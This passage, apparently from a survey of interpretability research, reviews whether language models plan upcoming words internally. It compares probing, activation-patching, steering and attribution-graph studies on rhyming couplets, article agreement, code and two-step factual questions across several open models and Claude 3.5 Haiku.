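The figure of 48 per cent somewhat overstates how much the single vector encodes about later tokens. The test used only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which favours predictable text. The network also keeps computing after the transplant, and when it predicts "York", the word "New" is already in its context. The linear decoders, which had no such help, were right only about a quarter of the time at the layer where the trained prompt did best.

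*Where's the Plan?* (2026) used linear probes to predict upcoming tokens in text that three models had generated from random passages. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight tokens ahead the probes did no better at any layer than guessing from overall token frequencies. The probes were trained on only 1,000 passages, so they may have missed something. Still, the results give little evidence that models routinely represent specific words far in advance when they write ordinary prose.

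### The length and subject of a response

A model might settle the general character of a response without settling its words. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, tried to predict six properties of a response from activations at the end of the prompt:

- the response's length in tokens
- the number of steps in a solution to a mathematics problem
- which of four animals a story continuation introduces
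- which of five options the model chooses after explaining its reasoning
- whether its answer to a hard multiple-choice question is correct
- whether it rightly agrees or disagrees with a factual claim.

The researchers used four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, along with the base models they were made from. The probes were small networks with one hidden layer. The predicted lengths and step counts correlated strongly with the real ones for the chat models, and less strongly for the base models. On the other four properties, the probes beat random guessing for both types of model. Probes trained on one dataset also worked on a second dataset for the same task, though less well. When the researchers asked the models to estimate the length of their own answers, the estimates were much worse than the probes' predictions.

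Random guessing is a weak baseline, however. Anyone who reads "Why are oceans important to the global ecosystem?" can tell that a chatbot's answer will be several sentences long. A medical question may look hard, and a network can represent that difficulty without having planned a wrong answer. A classifier given only the words of the prompt would have been a better comparison. To get more examples, Dong and colleagues also cut responses off a few tokens before the key word and added the activations at those points to the training, validation and test sets, so some of the predictions may have relied on text the model had already written.

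In two of the tasks, they also tracked the probes' accuracy over the course of the response. It started high, dipped in the middle and rose again towards the end. They suggest that the models first outline the response, then concentrate on local wording and finally return to the plan. A simpler explanation for the late rise is that the text already written narrows down what can follow. *LARFT* (2026), a paper on getting models to obey length instructions, tests these two possibilities separately for length. A probe at the first generated token tests whether the model has set a length in advance, and one at the last token tests whether it has kept count. A running count was readable from the second layer onwards.

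All of this is consistent with the token-level description, because the policy π already fixes the probability of every possible answer length. Anyone with access to the model can estimate the typical length by sampling answers. A probe gives an estimate before the model has written anything, which Dong and colleagues suggest could help allocate computing resources or stop a bad answer early.

In *ParaScopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct the text of the next paragraph. They recorded the residual stream of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, at the break between paragraphs. One decoder is a trained linear map from those activations to a vector that a separate program can turn into text. The other, which needs no training, copies the activations into a run of the same model with an otherwise empty prompt and lets the model write. For comparison,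 they gave a model only the first few tokens of the real paragraph. They scored each reconstruction by its similarity to the original, with 1 as the maximum.

| Source of the reconstruction | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Empty prompt | 0.20 |
| Activations copied into an empty prompt | 0.43 |
| First five tokens revealed | 0.50 |
| Trained linear map from activations | 0.55 |
| Full preceding text | 0.82 |

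The activations at the break were therefore about as informative as five tokens of the coming paragraph. Most of that information was about the subject. A language model acting as judge placed 76 per cent of the linear map's paragraphs in the same field as the original or a related one, compared with 51 per cent when ten tokens were available. But only 3 per cent of the linear map's paragraphs shared some of the original's supporting facts, compared with 15 per cent for the untrained method and 79 per cent for the model with the full text.

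The prompt may also explain much of this result. Each prompt asked for a piece with a given title and a brief list of topics, so a decoder could score well on subject by recovering the user's request, which was absent from the empty-prompt baseline. Decoding an outline of the entire document from activations at the end of the prompt gave weak results beyond the general subject.

Pochinkov and colleagues also tested when the next topic appears in Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google. Across 20 pairs of topics, the similarity between the decoded text and the second paragraph was 0.12 for tokens just before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 just after it. They conclude that the model does fairly little planning ahead and forms its plan for a paragraph when it gets there. The results fit that conclusion, but the decoder reads only one position at a time, so information about the second topic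 could be stored at earlier positions and retrieved by attention when the model reaches the break.

### Measuring the horizon without a probe

A probe's score depends partly on how powerful the probe is and how much data it was trained on, so Ustaomeroglu and colleagues instead used mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. They trained small transformers on several tasks. For each example, they took all the activations computed over the prompt below the final layer, and the final-layer vector from which the model chose a particular later token. A compression network turned each of these into one of a limited number of codes. The researchers then calculated the mutual information from how often the codes occurred together across the dataset.

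Without compression, the measure would be high at any distance, because under greedy decoding the full activations over the prompt determine every later choice. The compressed codes keep only coarse differences, and the score depends on which ones the compression network retains. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues acknowledge this dependence. They don't treat mutual information as a direct measure of planning, and they compare values only within the same experiment.

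On sentences from an artificial grammar, the prompt's code was most informative about the first generated token. Ten tokens later, the mutual information between the code and the generated token had fallen to about a fifth of its initial value. Much of the grammar is local, so a model can generate these sentences with little information about tokens further ahead.

The results were different for path-finding. Each prompt listed the edges of a graph in random order, and the model had to write a path from node 1 to node 2, such as "1 17 13 2". In four-node paths like this one, the prompt's code carried more information about the second intermediate node than about the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the node next to the goal is less uncertain, and they compare the pattern to a person solving the puzzle backwards. With six-node paths, the information stayed high across the later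 steps.

Each graph had two correct paths and a decoy that shared no nodes with them, so the researchers could test whether the activations contained traces of the correct path that the model didn't take. They divided the activations' mutual information with that path by their mutual information with the decoy, using only examples that the model solved. Some models were trained to predict only the next token, and others to predict several tokens at a time.

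| Path length | Training | Unused correct path ÷ decoy | Paths solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 nodes | Next token | 7.60 | 92% |
| 4 nodes | Several tokens | 6.29 | 88% |
| 6 nodes | Next token | 1.45 | 60% |
| 6 nodes | Several tokens | 1.82 | 85% |

All the ratios are above one, so the activations distinguish a usable route from a useless one even when the model takes a different route. We would expect this if the model compared routes before choosing, but also if it marked every node that connects to the goal and never compared complete routes. The token-level description may also include the alternative route, because π already covers both routes if the model gives some probability to the first step of each correct path.

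### Why later text is readable

A language model's activations can contain information about later tokens, even though training adjusts the network to predict each next token. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) distinguish two explanations. In pre-caching, the model computes something at one position that doesn't help predict the next token but will help later. In breadcrumbs, the features that best predict the next token also happen to be useful later.

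Ordinary training can produce pre-caching because later positions attend to earlier ones. When a prediction at a later position is wrong, the gradient flows back through attention and changes how the network computes at earlier positions. Wu and colleagues' myopic training blocks this gradient between positions but still lets the model attend to earlier ones. The computation at each position is then trained only to predict its own next token, and any help it gives to later positions is a by-product. If a myopic model does much worse than an ordinary one, the ordinary model must be benefiting from pre-caching.

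They first built a task that makes preparation worthwhile. At position n the model sees a random number xₙ and a switch zₙ, which is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. It has to output

yₙ = xₙ if zₙ = 0

yₙ = sin(10xₙ₋₁) + sin(10xₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀) if zₙ = 1

A two-layer transformer has difficulty computing ten sines at once. It can do much better by computing sin(10xₙ) at each position, before the value is useful, and adding up the stored values when the switch requires them.

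The ordinary models learned to do this. With p at 0.3, their error was 0.003, compared with 1.03 for the myopic models and 1.26 for always answering zero. Even with p at 0.01, when a stored sine has about a 90 per cent chance of never being needed, the errors were 0.096 for the ordinary models and 1.10 for the myopic ones. Linear probes found sin(10xₙ) in the activations after the first layer. A linear probe can't compute that sine from xₙ, because the two have almost no linear correlation, so the network must have computed it. Few probing studies of natural language can rule out so clearly that the probe did the computation itself.

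The results for language were different. Wu and colleagues trained 124-million-parameter models with the GPT-2 architecture on passages of 64 tokens. The ordinary model had a loss of 3.28 and the myopic one 3.40, where lower is better. A version that could see only the current token had a loss of 5.33. The myopic model kept about 94 per cent of the benefit of having context, even though its computation at each position was not trained to help predictions at later ones. They also trained a model to predict only the next token while it read its context from the ordinary model's activations. Its loss was 3.26, so the ordinary model gave up very little accuracy on the next token to help predict later ones.

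The breadcrumbs account thus explains most of what a small model does with ordinary text, but it may explain less in larger models. Wu and colleagues continued training Pythia models ranging from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and the gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with model size. Even the largest of these models is small by current standards, and a 64-token passage has few later tokens to prepare for.

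*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) describes another source of features that are irrelevant to the next token. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so a feature learned because it helps in one place can also appear where it is useless. The paper calls this circuit sharing. To remove it, the researchers use separate weights for the earlier and later parts of a text, and they add myopic training to block pre-caching too. So a feature that is irrelevant to the next token is not always preparation for something later.

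Breadcrumbs can involve planning, and pre-caching doesn't always. When the noun-first network completes "He works as", its representation of "accountant" helps to predict the very next token, "an". The representation therefore counts as a breadcrumb, and myopic training gives the network a reason to learn it. Yet the network chooses its article to suit a later noun, which is a clear case of latent planning. In the sine task, storing sin(10xₙ) is pure pre-caching, but it isn't planning, because the network doesn't use the stored value to choose intervening outputs that lead up to a later one.

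### When a readable future plays no part

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives an example of future tokens that can be read from a model's activations even though the model hasn't planned them. A model that always continues the sequence 0, 2, 4, 6 only needs to add two to the last number, but a probe could predict many of its later tokens because the current number determines them all. The same is true of a model that always outputs the same token.

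A probe can also find information that the model has but doesn't use. Suppose a network represents a story's season, and its winter stories usually feature a fox. A probe could learn to predict the fox from the representation of the season. But if the network bases the animal on the main character's name, changing its representation of the season will not change the animal, so the probe's correct predictions would not explain why the fox appears.

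Dong and colleagues left open whether the information they decoded influences generation. Hanna and Ameisen tested this for the animal task. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence that introduced a new animal. They used a probe on the last token of the prompt to predict which of the four most common animals would appear. For Llama-3-8B, one of the models in the original study, the probe scored between 0.6 and 0.7 out of 1 at every layer but the first, much as Dong and colleagues had found. For the newer Qwen-3 models, it scored near 0.6 on two and below 0.5 on the others.

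They then paired each prompt with another that had led to a different animal. While the model continued the first story, they replaced its activations at the last prompt token, at every layer, with those from the second story. If the information the probe had read was responsible for the choice, the second story's animal should have appeared. It did in fewer than 10 per cent of cases for every model tested, and in more than 70 per cent the original animal didn't change.

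This is strong evidence that the probe did not find a plan at that position, but weaker evidence that the models had no plan anywhere. A representation of the animal spread over several positions might have survived the swap, because the rest of the first story's prompt was still in place and later tokens could attend to it. Llama-3-8B also responded to the swap more often than the other models.

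More recent work tends to separate the two kinds of evidence. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) examines whether future story events can be read from activations and, separately, whether steering changes which events occur. *What's the plan?* (2026) looks for effects on both a rhyme word and the words before it.

Hanna and Ameisen doubt that the animal task requires planning. In one continuation, "a small, curious fox" darts into a garage. Many other animals are small and curious, so a model could write those words first and choose the fox afterward.

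## Evidence from changing a planned word inside the model

The second line of a rhyming couplet has to make sense and end on a particular sound. If the model doesn't prepare for that sound, it may reach the end of the line with no rhyming word that fits. Without a rhyme to meet, a model writing about a small, curious animal can wait until the last moment to choose the word "fox". Couplets also suit experiments because researchers know roughly where the rhyming word will come and can change the model's activations before the line begins.

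### The carrot and the rabbit

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, for a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Taking the most probable token at each step, the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers expected to find that the model improvised, reaching the last word without a plan and then choosing "rabbit" because features for the rhyme and the subject jointly favoured it.

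They traced the word with an attribution graph, which maps how features influence one another and the output during a particular forward pass. A network's own neurons make poor units for such a map, because most of them respond to several unrelated concepts. The researchers therefore trained a second network, a transcoder, to imitate the feed-forward blocks. A transcoder takes a block's input, h, and tries to reproduce the block's output by way of a much longer list of numbers, z:

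z = f(W₁h + b₁)

output ≈ W₂z + b₂

Training sets the weights W and biases b, and f is a simple nonlinear function. The entries of z are the features. Training penalises activity in z as well as errors in the output, so almost all features are zero on any given input, and those that are active each tend to represent one concept. To label a feature, researchers read the texts on which it is most active and check which tokens it promotes. Haiku's transcoder has 30 million features, each of which can contribute to the outputs of its own layer and later layers.

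To draw the graph for a prompt, researchers replace the feed-forward blocks with the transcoder and add an error term wherever its output differs from the original. They also fix the attention patterns and normalisation at their values from the real run, so that the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier features. This lets them calculate exactly how much one feature adds directly to another, or to the score of an output token. They then remove weak links until a person can read the graph. *Circuit Tracing* (2025), the companion paper on the method, demonstrates it on simple behaviours of an 18-layer model.

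An attribution graph describes the substitute network, so it only suggests hypotheses about the real one. Nobody can interpret the graph's error terms. The graph also doesn't explain why an attention head attended where it did, and Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) set out to fill that gap in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

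In the couplet, the graph led back from "rabbit" to the line break. Features at "it", the last word of the first line, activated features for that rhyme. These activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The "rabbit" features then helped make "rabbit" more likely at the end of that line.

The researchers tested this by changing activations in Haiku. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". They also suppressed the features for both "rabbit" and "habit" and injected a "green" feature taken from another poem, which made "green" a likely last word even though it doesn't rhyme. They tried this swap at each position, and it only had an effect at the line break. If the "green" feature simply raised the probability of "green" wherever it was active, the swap should also have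 worked just before the last word.

That is the forward half of latent planning. To study the backward half, in which the planned word affects the words before it, they drew a second graph for the word "like" in the middle of the line. The same "rabbit" features at the line break fed into features for comparisons, which promoted "like". When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model replaced "like" with a transition that suited "habit".

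Lindsey and colleagues also injected "rabbit" and "green" inside the model for a random sample of 25 poems and let it write the whole second line. The line ended with the injected word in 70 per cent of cases. One first line was "Boxes of books, a reader's delight". With "green" injected, the model continued "Shelves lined with stories, vibrant and green", and with "rabbit" it wrote about stories that make pages hop and bounce. The injected word fit some lines awkwardly, such as one about a bot named Claude "who tried to be helpful and green".

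As in the constructed a/an example, knowing the policy π isn't enough to predict what suppressing "rabbit" will do. We can predict it if we also know that, at the line break, the model has two candidates for the last word and builds the line towards the stronger one. Haiku's couplet is a real case of the noun-first mechanism, operating over a distance of several words.

It is less clear how often Haiku works this way. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may have missed some, or the model may not always plan. The researchers also chose their case studies from the prompts where the method succeeded. *What's the plan?* points out that outsiders can't repeat the experiment on Haiku because it is a closed model.

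### Two conditions for planning

Hanna and Ameisen split latent planning into two conditions that researchers can test in other models. The model's representation of the planned word must cause that word to appear more than one token later, and it must also cause the model to write a context that suits the word.

They use the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin" to show why the second condition matters. A model may already represent Austin when it reaches "Texas", and deleting that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But the model can write "is" without knowing the capital of Texas. Representing Austin early counts as planning only if it affects the words the model writes before "Austin".

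Hanna and Ameisen looked for planning in five Qwen-3 models from Alibaba, with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. Open models make such work repeatable, and Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) had announced a public library for drawing attribution graphs on them. Their three simplest tasks each called for a small grammatical word that has to agree with a later word:

- "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an", because of "accountant".
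- "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" should continue with "is", because of "1".
- A Spanish description of a sea animal with eight tentacles should continue with "el", because of "pulpo" (octopus).

The article task had 458 descriptions, of which 105 called for "an". All the models were good at producing "a", the more common article. The two smallest produced "a" every time, and only the 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80 per cent of the "an" cases right. When small models failed the verb task, they had the right number but the wrong verb, and wrote sentences such as "there are 1 dog".

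The attribution graphs contained features for the planned word. In the 14-billion-parameter model, a feature for accounting activated further features that promoted "an". Hanna and Ameisen tested the planning features by setting them to zero in cases a model had got right and multiplying them by five in cases it had got wrong. Setting them to zero reduced the probability of a correct "an", and boosting them raised it greatly, even in the middle-sized models that usually failed. Boosting randomly chosen features had no such benefit.

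Neither change had much effect when the correct article was "a". These models seem to write "a" by default, and planning features seem to matter mainly when they override that default. So a plan explains the "an" in "an accountant" but perhaps not the "a" in "a clerk", even for the same model and the same kind of prompt.

Hanna and Ameisen tried to rule out two explanations of these results that don't involve planning. The first is that the vector for "accountant" happens to point in a similar direction to the vector for "an" and raises the score of "an" directly. But when they changed the planning features and froze all the others, the effects were much weaker, so much of the effect must pass through intermediate features. The second is that the model treats "an accountant" as a single long word. That is harder to believe of "is 1 dog left", where models showed a similar mechanism.

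The Spanish task was much less successful. The models never got more than 60 per cent of the "la" cases right, they had few planning features, and changing those features had little effect. Hanna and Ameisen suspect that Qwen-3's Spanish is too weak. They got better results in Chinese, where a number needs a measure word that suits the noun, like "loaf" in "one loaf of bread". In ten sentences, they replaced the planning features for one noun with those for another. The smallest model then produced the second noun's usual measure word in 20 per cent of cases, and the best model did so in about 52 per cent. Ten sentences is a small sample, but the effect again increased with model size.

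This kind of agreement only requires a model to plan one word beyond the next. Couplets test whether the same models plan further ahead.

### A new rhyme in a line that doesn't fit it

Hanna and Ameisen collected 985 first lines and had each of five Qwen-3 models write the second. The largest model produced a true rhyme about 60 per cent of the time. Unlike Haiku's, its attribution graphs showed little sign of a plan at the start of the second line. A few tokens before the end, features that mark an approaching line ending in verse became active. These features caused attention heads to attend to the end of the first line, where features for the rhyme were active, and to carry the sound forward in time for the last word.

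Further interventions supported this account. When the researchers suppressed the features that mark an approaching line end, the larger models rhymed less than 20 per cent of the time but otherwise wrote fluently. When they boosted those features early in the line, the models rhymed more than two tokens early.

Next, they changed the rhyme itself by suppressing the features for its sound at the end of the first line and strengthening features for the sound of a different couplet. The models with 8 and 14 billion parameters then produced the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time. This effect is substantial because these models rhyme only about 60 per cent of the time without intervention, and it meets the first condition.

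The second condition requires the rest of the line to lead up to the new rhyme. The words before the rhyme did change, and in the larger models they changed by more than random sampling would explain. To test whether the new words suited the new rhyme better, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both the original line and the steered one, then had the model supply a last word for each while steering it towards the new rhyme. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often for both, so the steered line led up to it no better than the original did.

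For example, suppose steering changed a line about shadows into one about rivers. If "day" was equally likely to end either line, the model did not include the river as part of a plan to reach "day".

Some graphs for the larger models did contain features for a particular upcoming word, such as a feature for "night" before the phrase "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen strengthened such features while the models continued simple children's stories. In one story, this changed "saw a cat and started to follow it" to "saw a cat in the night". Only about 10 per cent of the largest model's outputs made sense, contained the target word and had preceding words adapted to it. These features may be an early form of planning over short phrases, but they appeared in few couplets.

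### Where the rhyme is stored

When the second line begins, the model can get the rhyme sound from the last word of the first line, such as "fright". The activations at the line break may also contain information about it. The line-break token is the same for every rhyme, so if a model relies on those activations for the rhyme sound, it must have moved the information there.

*Where's the Plan?* (May 2026) studies 14 models from three families: Qwen3, Google's Gemma-3 and Meta's Llama-3. The researchers first trained linear probes to predict the rhyming word that each model would write, and compared probes at the line break with probes at the first word of the second line. In Gemma-3, the line-break probes were more accurate by 0.11 in the model with 1 billion parameters and by 0.38 in the one with 27 billion. In Qwen3 and Llama-3 models of up to 8 billion parameters, the researchers couldn't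 distinguish this advantage from zero, but it was clear in the largest model of each family.

In a larger model, therefore, the rhyme can usually be read from the activations at the line break. To test whether the model uses this information, the researchers patched activations between pairs of prompts. In one pair, the first line ended "She felt a sudden sense of fright" in one prompt and "She felt a sudden sense of fear" in the other. They ran the model on the first prompt but replaced the activations at one position with those from the second prompt. If the model then wrote a line rhyming with "fear", such as "and hoped that someone would appear", the activations at that position controlled the rhyme.

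The table shows how often this happened when they replaced the activations at every layer of a position, with 100 completions for each figure.

| Model | New rhyme after patching the last word | New rhyme after patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15% | 2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 42% | 7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 53% | 2% |
| Qwen3 14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
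| Gemma-3 1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 4B | 78% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3 1B | 59% | 2% |
| Llama-3 3B | 87% | 0% |
| Llama-3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |

Patching the line break worked in only one of the 14 models. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, a probe could read the rhyme at the line break, but patching there made almost no difference. The line break probably picks up the sound by attending to the rhyme word, and nothing later makes much use of that information.

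The researchers patched Gemma-3-27B one layer at a time to trace where it carried information about the rhyme. In the early layers, changing the last word was highly effective and changing the line break was not. The pattern reversed around layer 30, and at layer 33 patching the line break produced the new rhyme 63 per cent of the time. The paper calls this a handoff. Changing the word works in the early layers because the change still reaches the line break, but after the handoff the information about the word's sound has already moved there.

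Attention is the only route between positions, so some attention heads must carry information about the sound from the rhyme word to the line break. The researchers ranked the heads by how strongly they attended from the line break to the rhyme word. Replacing the outputs of the top three at the line break had almost no effect, but replacing the top five produced the new rhyme in 46 per cent of completions. These heads might also have picked up differences from elsewhere in the prompt. To control for this, the researchers changed only the activations at the rhyme word and recorded the five heads' resulting outputs at the line break. They then ran the original prompt with just those outputs substituted. The new rhyme appeared 57 per cent of the time, which is 90 per cent of the effect of replacing everything at the line break at layer 33. Replacing the outputs of randomly chosen heads had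 no effect, nor did patching the feed-forward blocks.

These results rest on only five pairs of prompts. Within Gemma-3-27B, success at layer 33 ranged from 40 per cent for one pair to 90 per cent for another, so the figures could easily change with more examples. But the contrast with the other models is too large to be due to chance. The researchers also repeated the comparison with steering vectors for ten rhyme schemes. Again, only Gemma-3-27B among the three largest models responded at the line break, where its success rate reached 85 to 95 per cent between layers 30 and 40.

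Even for Gemma-3-27B, this is evidence only for forward planning. The score depends on the line's final word and doesn't measure whether the earlier words lead up to it. The prompts also supplied the first three words of the second line, such as "and hoped that", so the model couldn't adapt those to the new rhyme.

### What this means for the tokens as the state

These experiments don't affect the formal claim that the tokens are the state, because that claim only concerns unmodified models. But the patching results bear on a stronger claim, that the model itself works from the tokens. On this view, a model that has to produce a rhyme looks back at the word it must rhyme with and carries no separate record of the rhyme forward. This describes most of the tested models fairly well. "It looks up the last word of the previous line" is a mechanistic explanation, but it refers only to things in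 the token-level state. It also correctly predicts that replacing the activations at the line break will have no effect.

The explanation fails for Gemma-3-27B because, in the later layers, the activations at the line break control the rhyme even when they conflict with the word in the text. Haiku also seems to use more than the tokens in the text, since the features that controlled the last word it wrote were active at the line break and represented "rabbit", which wasn't in the text yet.

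However, the patched models wrote lines that rhymed with "fear" even though the text still contained "fright", so they were looking up the rhyme word in activations stored at that position rather than rereading the token. Those activations could hold more than the word's sound. A model could work out a list of candidate rhymes when it reads "fright", store the list there and retrieve it later. Replacing all the activations at that position would replace the list along with the word. The experiment therefore shows where later computation gets its information, but not how much of a plan is stored there.

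### Planning in models with a billion parameters

*What's the plan?* covers 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and reaches the much broader conclusion that implicit planning is universal and begins at about 1 billion parameters. The experiments use ten families of rhyming words. To steer a model from one family to another, the researchers average its activations over 85 first lines for each family and subtract one average from the other. They multiply the difference by 1.5 and add it to the residual stream at a single token while the model reads a new first line.

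Steering at the last word of the line worked consistently. The target rhyme appeared about as often as the correct rhyme did without steering, except in the models that were worst at rhyming. For example, Gemma-2-9B originally ended a couplet about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards a different sound, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

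Steering at the last word is weak evidence for the forward half of planning. Pushing the activations at "wing" towards those of words like "night" may only change the word that the model has to rhyme with, and a model that chooses its rhyme only at the last moment would respond in the same way. The paper's experiments on question answering avoid part of this difficulty because the researchers can steer at the question mark, which is the same token whatever the answer. They wrote questions for 20 pairs of nouns in which one takes "a" and the other "an", such as "heart" and "eye", and found that steering could change both the answer and the words before it. However, the difference between the two sets of questions may reflect their subjects as well as their answers, so the steering may not isolate a plan.

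To test for backward planning, the researchers take a second line that a model has written, such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick", and delete its last word. They then show the model this fragment without the first line, so that it has no rhyme to match. If the model was writing towards the rhyme when it produced the line, the fragment alone should make a word from that rhyme family more likely. It did so more often than chance in every model tested.

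This result is harder to dismiss, but it could have causes other than planning. A first line that ends in "night" is often about darkness or the moon, and so is the line after it. A fragment about the moon makes "light" a likely continuation whether or not the model had planned it. Comparing steered and unsteered continuations of the same first line reduces this problem, because both start from the same subject.

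Hanna and Ameisen found no such preparation in Qwen-3, but their test kept steering the model towards the new rhyme while it chose the last word. Strong steering could have hidden a slight contribution from the line. *What's the plan?* removes the first line, which makes a slight preference easier to detect. The words that a small model writes may make the rhyme more likely without determining it.

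### Improvising a poem and planning a program

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the carrot couplet to Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller open model from Google. It wrote a good second line, "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but they found no evidence that it had planned the line. Features that promoted "habit" began to matter only at the final token, where cues from the sound of "grab it" and the compulsion in "had to" combined.

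One test for planning checks whether a model, while predicting one token, is already preparing for a later one. The test requires a feature that promotes the later token, meaning that the token is among those whose scores the feature raises most. Suppressing the feature must change the next token and at least one of the tokens in between, and it must remove the later token from the output altogether. If suppression works only immediately before the later token, the case counts as improvisation.

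This test covered 60 short Python tasks that the chat version of Gemma-2-2B had solved. It classed 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. The rest were ambiguous, for instance because the supposed plan was a word already in the prompt or because suppression made the model write nonsense.

In one of the planning cases, the program had to sort a list of pairs by their second element. Python counts from zero, so the code needs the index 1 near the end of the line. Features for "1" were already active when the model wrote the comma after the list's name. When the researchers suppressed them, the model closed the bracket instead, and the program no longer sorted by the second element. A comma is only useful there if a sorting rule follows, so the model's choice of the comma depended on a token it had not yet written.

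Another case is less convincing. The model wrote the formula n(n+1)(n+2)/6 for the nth tetrahedral number, and the test traced its plan for the "2" back to the word "find" in the instructions. In the paper's prompt format, "find" comes before the description of what to find. Activations at a given position depend only on the text up to that point, so those at "find" can't contain a plan for this particular formula. They may belong to a general feature that happens to promote "2", so that suppressing it disrupts the "2". Nainani and colleagues acknowledge that some features passed both parts of the test even though most of the tokens they promoted were unrelated to the task.

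The base version of the chat model solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. On the tetrahedral task, it had features for the correct "2" and for a minus sign that led to a wrong formula. Suppressing the minus-sign features made it write the correct formula. Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning, the training that turns a base model into an assistant, improves the choice between plans but doesn't create the ability to plan.

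### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement is about what to call planning. In most of the models that *What's the plan?* and *Where's the Plan?* cover, changing the activations at the last word of the first line changes the rhyme. One paper takes this as evidence of a plan at that word. The other describes it as the model continuing to use the rhyme word, and attributes a new planning site only to Gemma-3-27B. So "universal" and "one model in 14" can both be fair summaries of very similar behaviour.

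The requirements for backward planning also differ. Nainani and colleagues require only that the intervening tokens change, whereas Hanna and Ameisen also require those tokens to suit the planned word. Under the looser requirement, Qwen-3's couplets would count as some evidence of backward planning, because steering changed the middle of the line. The stricter requirement seems right if "planning" is to mean more than an early influence on later text, since almost any change to a model's activations will alter some of the words that follow.

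The methods can also miss plans. A transcoder that has no feature for a word can't reveal a plan to write it, and a patch at one position may leave a copy of the plan elsewhere. A positive result is therefore more informative than a negative one, if the intervention leaves the output coherent. Suppressing a representation the model formed itself, as in the "rabbit" and "accountant" experiments, gives better evidence of how it normally works than inserting one. *Where's the Plan?* acknowledges this limit for the Gemma-3-27B result, since the activations at the line break might have such influence only when someone inserts them.

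Some of the differences between models are probably real. Haiku and Gemma-2-2B both completed the carrot couplet with a rhyme, but apparently by different mechanisms. Size doesn't fully explain the differences, since the 27-billion-parameter Gemma-3 model relies on the line break while a 70-billion-parameter Llama model does not. The tokeniser can't be the reason Gemma-3 27B relies on it. Gemma's tokeniser splits a comma and a line break into two tokens where the other families merge them, but the smaller Gemma-3 models have the same tokeniser and don't use the line break. Nobody has identified what in the architecture or training makes the difference.

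Within a family, however, the signs of planning mostly become stronger with size. Only the larger Qwen-3 models passed the article test, and in all three families the rhyme was easier to read at the line break in larger models. Even the largest of these open models are modest compared with current frontier systems, and Haiku was a small commercial model from 2024. The negative results are therefore weak evidence about the most capable models, whose activations researchers outside the companies can't examine.

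Training may matter as much as size. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary pre-training puts little pressure on a model to plan. If the model predicts "a" where the text has "an accountant", the penalty is small and applies to one token, because the model then predicts the noun with the correct "an" already in place. A model that learns from its own responses has to continue from its mistake. Reinforcement learning should therefore reward planning more strongly, but none of these experiments isolates its effect. Comparisons with base models are mixed. Qwen-3's base versions were slightly better than its chat versions at choosing "an", but much worse at choosing "is" for a single animal.

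## Evidence of reasoning steps that are never written

Some questions call for an intermediate step that, unlike a planned rhyme word, never appears in the text. The obvious way to complete "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" involves first identifying the state as Texas, which is named in neither the question nor the answer.

A model could answer "Austin" without first identifying Texas, because Dallas and Austin occur together in many texts and the model could have learned to associate the two names directly. As in the a/an example, the two mechanisms can produce the same policy but respond differently to a change inside the network. If someone replaces the network's internal representation of Texas with that of another state, a model that works in two steps should name that state's capital, while one that relies on the direct association should still answer "Austin".

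Lindsey and colleagues tried this on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their attribution graph led from features for Dallas to features for Texas, and from there to "Austin". When they suppressed the Texas features and injected features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Injecting features for Georgia instead gave "Atlanta". The graph also contained a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the unmodified model probably uses the direct path and the path through Texas at once.

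### How often models combine two facts

One question about Dallas is weak evidence of a general ability, and earlier studies had given mixed results. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024), Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues gave Llama 2 models prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the unstated step is Stevie Wonder. They tested whether the models recalled the singer internally and whether stronger recall affected the answer. For some types of question, they found signs of both steps in more than 80 per cent of prompts. On average, however, the evidence was substantial only for the first step, which was also the only one that improved with model size.

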